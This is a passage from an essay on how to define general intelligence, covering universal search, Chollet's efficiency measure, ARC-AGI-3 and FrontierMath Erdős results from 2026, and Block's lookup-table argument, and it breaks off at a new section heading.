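Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would rule out a system that had to be good at everything at once. But reachability requires only that the agent could reach any one result, not all of them. A learner that takes tasks as they come doesn't have to divide its energy in advance, just as a child can learn any of the world's languages but not all of them.

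So the two sides largely agree on the facts and differ over whether to ignore limits of time and memory. Neither position identifies what humans have and chimpanzees lack, because every finite agent is specialised if those limits count, and an appeal to Turing machines also covers the empty laptop if they don't. Hassabis does speak of learning, which the laptop can't do. But a brain being an approximate Turing machine is a reason to think it could run any program, and it might still be unable to find the program by itself.

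### One way of being general

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, argues that general intelligence requires a particular kind of mechanism. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he says that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and that there may be only one way to have it. He supports both claims by analogy. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness is much weaker than one that has it, so a capability can be all-or-nothing. The rules of probability theory follow from a few simple requirements on sound reasoning, so a capability may also have only one correct form.

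He then argues that humans have the general capability. People can model any mathematical object, and they can group many objects and reason about the group as one object. For example, they can treat a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. These groups follow different rules from their parts, as a ball does from its particles, and people can master those rules too. If everything in the world can be described mathematically, people can therefore comprehend any system, using pen and paper when their memory runs out.

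Ruthenis's last step is to argue that every general agent needs this same capability. An agent is part of a world too big to fit inside its mind, so it has to work with summaries, and it can't know beforehand what the next useful summary will look like. It may face chemistry one day and geopolitics the next. Ruthenis concludes that any generally capable agent would have to be capable "in the exact sense that humans are".

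If he is right, any two systems with unlimited reach would share the same core mechanism, so no two would differ only in how they reach their results. The conceptual question would remain, because two properties can always occur together and still be different, but the answer would not change which actual systems count as generally intelligent.

The analogies don't support a claim this strong. Ruthenis needs a capability that is all-or-nothing and has only one possible mechanism, and neither example meets both conditions. Turing completeness is all-or-nothing, but countless systems have it, including some that work as differently as a paper tape machine, the lambda calculus and the Game of Life. Probability theory has a single set of rules, but they only determine which degrees of belief are consistent with each other. In David Marr's terms, they specify what a system computes and leave the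 algorithm open. A reasoner can also follow them more or less closely, so following them isn't all-or-nothing.

Ruthenis also weakens the link between mechanism and results. He concedes that the core of general intelligence could form in a machine before it had much computing power or much influence over what the machine did, just as humans with modern brains spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers. From the outside, such a machine would look like one without the core. He thinks language models are hard to judge for this reason. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out that 3 plus vulpnftj is 2. Ruthenis suspects that the model only inserts the new word into a solution it learned in training, but he admits that the models' sophistication makes him check his assumptions.

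### A short program that reaches everything checkable

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a much simpler way of reaching a vast range of results. His method, universal search, applies to any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution. Factoring a large number is one such problem, because a computer can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. Finding a mathematical proof is another, if the proof is in a language that a computer can verify.

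Universal search tries all possible programs, including those that never stop. It does this by sharing out time, and short programs get more of it:

1. Write programs as strings of bits, in a code where no program forms the beginning of a longer one.
2. In round k, run every program of at most k bits. A program of l bits gets 2^(k−l) steps.
3. When a program produces an output, check whether the output solves the problem. The steps of the check come out of that program's allowance.
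4. If an output passes, stop. Otherwise begin round k+1, in which every program gets twice as many steps as before.

In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets 4 and a 10-bit program gets 1. A program stuck in a loop runs only until it has used up its steps, so nobody has to work out in advance which programs will stop. The rule about beginnings keeps the total for round k to at most 2^k steps.

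Suppose some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It will succeed in the first round where its allowance reaches t. By then the whole search has taken about 2^l × t steps, and always less than four times that. The user doesn't need to know which program it is or anything else about it.

The t in this formula does little damage. The 2^l is ruinous. If the successful program needs 1,000 steps and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, the search takes roughly this long:

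| Length of the successful program | Time for the search |
|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 19 minutes |
| 70 bits | 2 weeks |
| 80 bits | 38 years |
| 90 bits | 39,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million years |

A hundred bits is very little. The word "intelligence", stored as plain text, takes up 96.

Universal search is still almost optimal in theory, because the factor 2^l depends on the successful program and doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If a 100-bit program can factor numbers, universal search takes at most a fixed multiple of that program's time on every number. Computer scientists often ignore fixed multiples when they compare methods, and by that standard no method of solving checkable problems is better. Unlike AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, universal search is also an ordinary program that is easy to write.

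### Whether universal search is general

The reachability view seems to imply that universal search counts as general, at least for checkable problems, because it will eventually solve any such problem that some program can solve. The view ignores time, so it can't exclude universal search for taking 40 million years. Its defenders rely on ignoring time when they call humans general despite their slowness at chess. Someone could accept this result and say that generality is common and easy to achieve, and that speed is rare and valuable.

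But "general intelligence" was a name for whatever lets humans learn so many more things than chimpanzees do, and universal search works very differently. It learns nothing from its failures, and after solving one problem it starts the next from the first program again, even if the two problems are almost the same. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as something that quickly finds good guidelines for a new environment "without needing a lot of trial-and-error", but universal search consists of trial and error. It also needs someone else to state the problem and provide a way to check the answer, whereas the kind of mind Deutsch describes would find its own problems.

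If Deutsch is right that some program could think as a person does, universal search will eventually run that program, along with all the others, for a tiny fraction of its time. The search might then solve a problem that needs insight because that program had the insight. It would be natural to credit the program and treat the search as the place where it ran, like a laptop with the right software installed.

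Ruthenis claims that there is only one way to be general, and universal search is a problem for that claim whether or not it counts as general. If it does, there are at least two ways, since universal search works nothing like a human mind. If it doesn't, being able to reach every result is not enough, and general intelligence also depends on how results are reached, such as by learning from experience or within a reasonable time.

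The second answer fits the ordinary idea better. It limits the reachability view to identifying agents that no amount of time could help. The player who always guesses "one" in the coin game will keep guessing "one" no matter how many heads come up. A table of products up to 999 × 999 will never contain 1,234 × 5,678. These limits differ in kind from slowness, and a test score may not reveal them.

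### Goals that no agent can attain

On the reachability view, failing at a goal that no possible agent could achieve doesn't count against an agent, so the view needs an account of which goals those are. Some are contradictory, like drawing a square circle. Others are less obviously impossible. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so an agent that can't do this either is no less general for it.

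Single cases are harder to classify. Suppose a program never stops, but nobody can prove it. The question "Will it stop?" has a correct answer, and a trivial program that prints "no" gives it. Universal search runs the trivial program within the first few rounds, but it also runs one that prints "yes", and it cannot check which answer is right. If printing the right word is enough, the goal is attainable, possibly even by flipping a coin. It makes more sense to require that the agent can also recognise the answer as correct, and then the goal may be out of reach for every agent.

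The same problem affects tests that use unsolved mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a test in which an AI system must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They note that a conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved. No system could then complete the task. In another set of open problems, the task is to find an object, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. A computer can confirm that an object works but not that none exists. The organisers of that set estimate that 10 to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. Failing one of those problems doesn't show a limit of the system, but nobody yet knows which ones they are.

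Goals that involve acting in the world raise a deeper difficulty. Consider again the two worlds that look alike at the start but reward opposite doors. An agent can get full reward in either world if it happens to prefer the right door. But any agent that chooses without randomness will permanently lose all reward in one of the two worlds, so it cannot reach a result that is attainable. Taken literally, the reachability view therefore implies that no such agent is general. An agent that tosses a coin avoids certain failure in one world but risks failure in both.

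The view works better where a mistake only wastes time, as in mathematics and much of science, because a wrong guess can be thrown away and replaced. This may be why Deutsch speaks of explaining things, and why universal search deals with solutions that can be checked. Applying the view to agents that drive cars or run companies means leaving out situations where one wrong move can't be undone, including many of the most important ones.

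### What a budget changes

Every possible result in the Lean test can be checked, so universal search would eventually settle each of the 68 conjectures that has a proof or a disproof. In that sense, a program a few pages long could already settle all of those. But mathematicians want to know what a system can do with the time and money somebody might spend.

The research organisation Epoch AI fixed such an amount in the test reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each of five AI models got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the conjectures he found most interesting and difficult from those still open in August 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four models settled none.

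Epoch AI also ran further attempts with the same model, less systematically and with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra settled five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

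The attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's researchers completed another 172 attempts, covering most of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded.

Problem 1 shows how much can depend on the exact cost limit. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 qualify, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Erdős, who first worked on the problem in 1931, conjectured that the largest number could never be smaller than in the doubling pattern by more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved this during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the disproof because it cost $405, which was over the limit. They had originally calculated the cost using an older model's prices, because OpenAI had not published Astra's, and those turned out to be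 about half the real ones. At the lower prices, Astra would have scored three with the same proofs.

The required form of the answer also affects the cost. Before this test, an OpenAI model had settled another of Erdős's problems, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof in ordinary mathematical language was 18 pages long. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the short proof could cite. A system could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before producing a version that Lean accepts.

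Solving a problem once proves that a system can reach the result, but the system may fail on other attempts. Astra solved five problems, two of them in only one of three attempts, so a researcher who stopped after two attempts might easily have concluded that those two were beyond it. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

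When a budget is set, reachability becomes a matter of degree. Astra resolved two conjectures at $300 an attempt and five after much more spending. The number it could resolve at $3,000 or $30,000 an attempt is unknown. These figures measure success at a given price, so anyone who reports them has to decide how much the price should count.

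## Generality as efficiency

If one mathematician could settle a conjecture in a week and another would need ten thousand years, both could reach the result, but few people would call them equally intelligent. The efficiency view treats this difference as the important one. An agent may need examples, prior knowledge, computing power, time or energy to master something new, and versions of the view differ over which of these to count.

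François Chollet gave the best-known version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. The skill may reflect the developers' efforts more than the system's ability to cope with anything new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, relative to the system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

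### The parts of Chollet's definition

The scope is the set of tasks the measure averages over, and somebody has to choose it. Chollet wanted to measure human-like intelligence, which he considered general only in a limited sense, so he chose the kinds of tasks humans can learn.

For each task, the measure uses three quantities besides skill, all expressed as a share of the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

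- Prior knowledge is the part of that program the agent already has when it first meets the task.
- Experience is the relevant information that the agent encounters while learning and does not yet have. Irrelevant data does not count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the program that the training examples leave open. It is 0 if the shortest program that fits the examples also handles every later case.

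In simplified form, the score for one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose three agents learn to recognise pictures with mirror symmetry. The shortest program for this is 100 bits long, and the examples account for only half of it, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. All three agents learn to sort every new picture correctly, so each has a skill of 1.

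| Agent | Examples needed | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 10 million | 0.4 | 49.6 | 0.01 |
| Pre-equipped agent | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The slow learner's experience is far above 1 because it absorbs so little from each picture that later pictures keep repeating information it has yet to learn. It needed a million times as many examples as the quick learner, but its score is only a hundred times lower because the measure counts information rather than examples. In practice the gap would be wider, because ten million different pictures leave less of the rule undetermined than ten do, so the slow learner would also have a lower generalisation difficulty.

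The pre-equipped agent needed only one example, but its designers had supplied nearly all of the rule, so it scores half as much as the quick learner. A stored table of products scores zero for multiplying numbers up to 999. Its "training" included every question it can answer, so answering them requires no generalisation.

Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the universal intelligence score Υ. The line between prior knowledge and skill at learning is also unclear. An agent that tries symmetrical rules first will need few examples here, and this habit could count as skill at learning or as prior knowledge about which rules are common. Any learner that generalises well must favour some rules in advance, as the "no free lunch" theorems imply. Chollet's measure gives credit for how well an agent learns and subtracts credit for what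 it already knows, so the agent's score depends heavily on how such a habit is classified.

Intelligence may involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, quotes him as distinguishing intelligence, a process, from skill, its output. One speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. An expert who has stopped learning is a difficult case for the reduction, because she may still solve hard problems in her field every day, and it would be odd to say that she no longer had any intelligence.

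### Data, computing and energy

Chollet's ratio has no term for computation, so an agent could get a high score by learning from ten examples even if it had to run a supercomputer for a year after each one. Universal search, which tries all programs in order of length and speed, is an extreme case. If the first program it finds that fits ten examples happens to be the right one, it has used no more data than a quick human learner, though it may have run for millions of years.

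The opposite combination is common too. A program that only keeps running counts does little work on each example but may need millions of examples before its counts are reliable. Which kind of efficiency matters more depends on what is scarce. A doctor facing a rare disease has few cases to learn from and plenty of time to think about them, while a spam filter has many messages but only a fraction of a second for each.

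A third measure, from Djordjevic's *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), divides the useful information a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning. Djordjevic compares three simple agents that each observe two bits, only one of which determines the right action. The first agent stores the relevant bit, the second memorises all four combinations, and the third stores the irrelevant bit. The first two make no mistakes in training, but if erasing information takes the theoretical minimum energy, the second uses 24 units to the first's 16, which makes it a third less efficient.

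Djordjevic measures capability separately, as average success across a range of environments. When he added more irrelevant bits, the first agent scored 1.00 for capability and the memoriser scored 0.54. Because the two measures are separate, the expert who has stopped learning can have zero current efficiency, since she is gaining no useful information, and still be as capable as ever.

### Scarcity as part of intelligence

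Some definitions go further and make scarcity a condition of intelligence. In a definition that Legg and Hutter quote, the AI researcher Pei Wang describes intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Wang's definition differs from Chollet's ratio, under which an agent with plentiful resources can still score well if it needs few of them. Taken literally, it excludes AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and never has to approximate. It also excludes a long-multiplication program that always has enough time to finish, because the program follows a method known to work and so has nothing to adapt to.

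In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed that AI researchers replace generality with adaptability as their goal. They judge adaptability by the time a system takes to learn a new task and the range of tasks it can learn. Their target, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do.

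Their main argument is that a definition based on learning makes generality easier to measure. The obvious measure is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on what a system can already do requires a test for every task, and the list of tasks keeps growing. They also reject Chollet's definition because he calls human intelligence general while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense.

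That objection concerns the word "general" more than the measure. Chollet also measures how well a system learns new tasks, and he could drop the word without changing his formula. The proposal still requires someone to decide which tasks are important and how to count their range, which is close to the success view's problem of how to weight environments. "Speed" is also ambiguous. A system might learn a task in an hour because it needs few examples, or because it processes billions of them on a very large computer.

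### Legg and Hutter's objection

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. If every real agent has limited resources, as seems to be the case, they see no need to mention the limits. If the limits are not fundamental, mentioning them gives the wrong result. Someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had abundant resources.

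Legg and Hutter add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as a central goal of AI research, since researchers want as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computing. But on their account, needing less computing to reach a given level of intelligence does not make a system more intelligent.

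The rat is a good counterexample to any definition that divides ability by brain size or energy. It is not a counterexample to Chollet's definition, because his formula includes neither. If the rat and the human start with the same knowledge and learn equally well from the same examples, they get the same score.

The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. Limits that apply to every agent can still separate agents, because some use their resources better than others. Legg and Hutter could reply that such differences show up in results, since a slow thinker will miss opportunities. This is often true in the real world, but in their formal framework the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. An agent that needs a thousand years for each move gets the same Υ as one that makes the same moves in a second each.

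Wang would have to accept that a machine with unlimited computing power is not intelligent, however much it achieves. He could defend this by saying that intelligence is what an agent needs when it cannot calculate the best answer. This use of the word is coherent, but further from ordinary usage than Legg and Hutter's.

Υ ignores how much computing an agent uses, but it gives a higher score to agents that learn quickly from past data, and Legg and Hutter accept that such an agent is in a sense "data efficient". Learning quickly helps because any reward an agent misses while learning lowers its total. Suppose that an environment shows the three agents from the example one picture per round for a million rounds, giving a millionth of a point for each correct answer, and that each agent guesses until it has learned the rule. The slow learner is still guessing at the end and gets about 0.5.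 The quick learner misses only about five correct answers and gets 0.999995. If the environment spread the same reward over a trillion rounds, the slow learner would also get 0.999995, so the advantage of learning quickly depends on how long the environment lasts.

The two sides therefore disagree less about fast learning than about prior knowledge. In the million-round environment, the pre-equipped agent does best because it starts answering correctly after one picture, but Chollet's formula ranks it below the quick learner. Legg and Hutter can answer that a built-in rule for symmetry helps only where symmetry earns reward, so an agent with only that rule will do badly across the full range of environments. Chollet can reply that no real test covers that range. Developers usually know roughly what a test will contain and can prepare a system for it, and a test of skill alone would not reveal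 that they had.

### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test with his definition in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule and too few examples for statistical learning from that task alone.

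The tasks use no language or factual knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a shape can be inside another shape. Since nearly everyone has this knowledge, differences in scores should reflect differences in learning. A second version, in 2025, used harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per task on average in this version, compared with about 30 in the first.

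*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the third version, a set of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, and in some games can also select a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also tried to keep the games from resembling each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

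The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, the system gets

(h ÷ a)²

for that level, up to a limit slightly above full marks. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth makes up a third of the score and the first only a fifteenth. To save money, the testers stop a system once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level.

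This rule counts only what the player does in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computing doesn't count against a system. A system that considers a thousand plans before pressing a key gets the same score as one that sees the right move at once. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the number of actions as a single measure of data, time, computing and risk, but the number mainly reflects data and risk.

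### The human baseline

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one of the public games solved it, but only six of twelve solved another. In the second version of the test, each task had also been solved by at least two people, while the average human score was 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

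The baseline h for a level comes only from people who completed it. The designers rank these people from fewest actions to most and use the middle result, or the worse of the two middle results if the number of people is even. For example, they use the third-best result out of four or five.

The forum user momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that these choices guarantee high human scores, penalize any result below the human level and hide results above it. The complaint is fair about the headline comparison. The 100% for humans is the share of games that at least two people could finish, whereas an AI system's percentage measures efficiency, and squaring lowers it. But the rules alone do not account for the low early scores. A system that completed every level with twice the baseline number of actions would have scored 25%, and in March 2026 no leading model came near that.

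### Scores from March to September 2026

The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of four leading models at the test's release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 did worst with 0.10%. These scores come from games the foundation keeps private.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and turns. The Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes that it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between turns and condensing long histories.

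News reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% to 7.8%. Sol's scores also depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that they tripled when Sol's reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

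With OpenAI's method of managing memory, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Its testers found instead that leading models tend either to fail at a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they figure out how it works.

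Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but it cost far more per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games. Human participants received about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though this comparison is rough because prices for AI models cover much more than electricity.

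### Efficient learning or extensive training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who sees the results as an advance in how efficiently the model learns. A sceptic could say that Astra needed few actions because its training had already taught it most of what it had to know, as with the agent that knew the symmetry rule in advance.

Something like this probably happened with the first two versions of the test. The foundation's researchers believe that leading models had trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The researchers found evidence of such training in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers,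 and nobody had told it which colour each number stood for, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code.

A model prepared in this way still sees only a few examples of each new puzzle, so it appears to learn very efficiently. In Chollet's terms, the preparation has moved information from experience to prior knowledge, and the test measures only experience.

The third version has several defences against this. Most of its games are private, and the designers made them harder than the public ones and deliberately different. Official scores also exclude systems built specially for the test. An early experiment showed that this kind of preparation can help on one game and not on another. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness whose developers, at Duke University, had worked with a few of the public games. On another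 game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

Astra's 62.7% is hard to explain by that kind of preparation, since the Standard harness contains no strategies for the games. Its notes also show that it learned as it played. It recorded the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of its plans in a compact notation it invented for each game. In a separate trial in which Astra could write programs, it played a maze game by first writing a program to find routes, then adding one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols, a sequence that a stored solution to that maze would not produce.

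However, an agent that learns during a game may also have prepared extensively. Practice on thousands of other games may have taught it how to explore, which kinds of rule to try first and how to keep useful notes. Whether this counts against the agent depends on the unclear line between knowledge and skill at learning. People also come to a new game with years of experience handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games.

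Even when designers limit the knowledge a game requires, they cannot control what a player already knows. If we count experience from the first screen, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the people who set the baseline. If we count from the start of training, nobody outside OpenAI has the information to make the comparison, and it is unclear what the matching figure for a human would be. Counting from birth leaves out whatever evolution contributed to core knowledge, but including all of evolution would make every human a very slow learner.

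ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. Its stated reason has more to do with what the games cover than with how Astra was prepared for them. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and a system that learns them quickly may not learn as quickly in situations that have neither.

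## The lookup-table argument that inner workings matter

You can tell little from a test score about how developers prepared an agent, and even less about what happens inside the agent while it works. According to the process view, what happens inside matters even when the behaviour is fixed. The best-known argument for this view is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, although one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

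### The definition Block attacks

Block wanted to refute the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could find, so he improved the usual one before arguing against it. The simplest version counts a system as intelligent if it passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. This makes intelligence depend on how gullible the judge is. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. It had no intelligence, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd.

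Block therefore removed the judge. He granted his opponents that someone could define a "sensible" reply without using the idea of intelligence. A system would then be intelligent if it were disposed to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

But an intelligent person may have no such disposition. She may be paralysed, or believe that she benefits from seeming stupid. She still has the capacity to reply sensibly, so Block changed the definition again. He defined intelligence, at least in conversation, as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

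This version avoids the objections that refuted behavioural definitions of pain. A good actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, so behaving as if in pain is not enough for being in pain. It is much harder to imagine someone who seems intelligent in every possible conversation without being intelligent, but Block set out to describe such a case.

### The machine

Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, because a person can type only so much in that time and English has a finite number of words. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through all of these conversations and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

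The machine stores these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is over.

Block also describes a version that saves space by storing a tree. The programmers choose one reply to each opening remark, then one reply to each answer the judge might give, and so on. Even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, the tree would need 1,110 replies for three turns and more than 10⁵⁰ for fifty.

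Such a machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone can type in an hour, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block's argument rules out only one kind of process, in which a very simple mechanism searches an enormous memory, and leaves open how many others would qualify as intelligent. He imagines meeting Martians who trade with humans and contribute to their journals, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He admits that he cannot say what "richness" of processing a system needs to be intelligent. But he doesn't think he has to, since one can reject a definition of life that includes paper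 clips without having a better definition.

The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. Block supposes that the Martians' eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence, and a robot with that table would act as intelligently as a person in every situation it could meet.

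### Why the machine only has to be logically possible

Block's argument requires only that his machine be conceivable without contradiction, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He thinks the laws of nature may even allow some version of the machine. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, it would be wrong to define "having a heart" as "having kidneys", and one imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys is enough to show it. In the same way, one imaginary machine that replies sensibly without intelligence is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as sensible replying.

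This argument does not refute the weaker claim that, in the real world, anything that converses sensibly for an hour is intelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, cites two philosophers, Copeland and Proudfoot, who think Turing meant only this. If they are right, a machine that could not exist is not a counterexample to Turing's claim.

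Block also considers whether the definition might be a law of psychology, which would only have to hold where human psychology does. He replies that his machine would at most break laws of physics, not laws of psychology. Storage limits depend on physical facts such as how finely matter can be divided, and people with ordinary human minds could live in a universe where matter divided endlessly and the tapes fitted into a head-sized space. This reply is less convincing than his main point, because someone who proposes a psychological law may intend it only for creatures in a universe with our physics.

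### How large the table would be

The estimates of the table's size differ enormously, depending on how much the judge may type.

- Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily" as he says, that 10¹⁵ sentences of twenty words make sense. An hour with a hundred of them gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.
- Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, of these.
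- McDermott lets the judge type up to 85 words at a time, mostly common ones. That gives about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn, and so more than 10^18,000 sequences of fifty inputs.

For comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms and a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is far smaller than any particle.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question around and asked how long a test such a machine could survive. He estimated that English speech carries about 5 bits of information per word. At 200 words a minute, that is 16.7 bits a second, so there are about 2^(16.7 × t) different conversations of t seconds. A machine needs at least one bit of storage for each of them. With S bits of storage, it can therefore last for at most

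t = log₂(S) ÷ 16.7 seconds.

Every additional second multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000, so even absurdly generous assumptions buy very little time.

| Storage | Longest possible test |
|---|---|
| One bit in every cubic Planck length of the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe with ten times the radius | 37.2 seconds |
| The same density, but close enough for signals to arrive in time | About 27 seconds |
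| The same density, within a radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds |
| A terabit per cubic centimetre, within a radius of one mile | 5.6 seconds |

The third row accounts for the speed of light. If the test lasts 27 seconds, storage more than 27 light-seconds away is useless. In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber says a test of a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all".

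His calculation completely resolves a practical worry. A judge who has talked to something for a minute can be sure, without opening it, that it isn't just reading its replies from a table of all possible conversations. Shieber had argued earlier that a Turing test can reveal the extra conditions that critics want to add to sensible behaviour. Block could accept all this, because in both arguments conversation serves as evidence of what is going on inside. He denied only that intelligence consists in conversation, and the laws of physics cannot settle whether he was right.

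These figures also don't apply to every smaller machine. Block suggested that a small tree of replies, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. McDermott objects that nobody has shown how tricks could shrink such a tree enough, and that anyone who managed it would be doing serious AI research. A machine made that way would not be a plain table, and it would be much less obvious that the machine lacked intelligence.

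### Putting a limit on size into the definition

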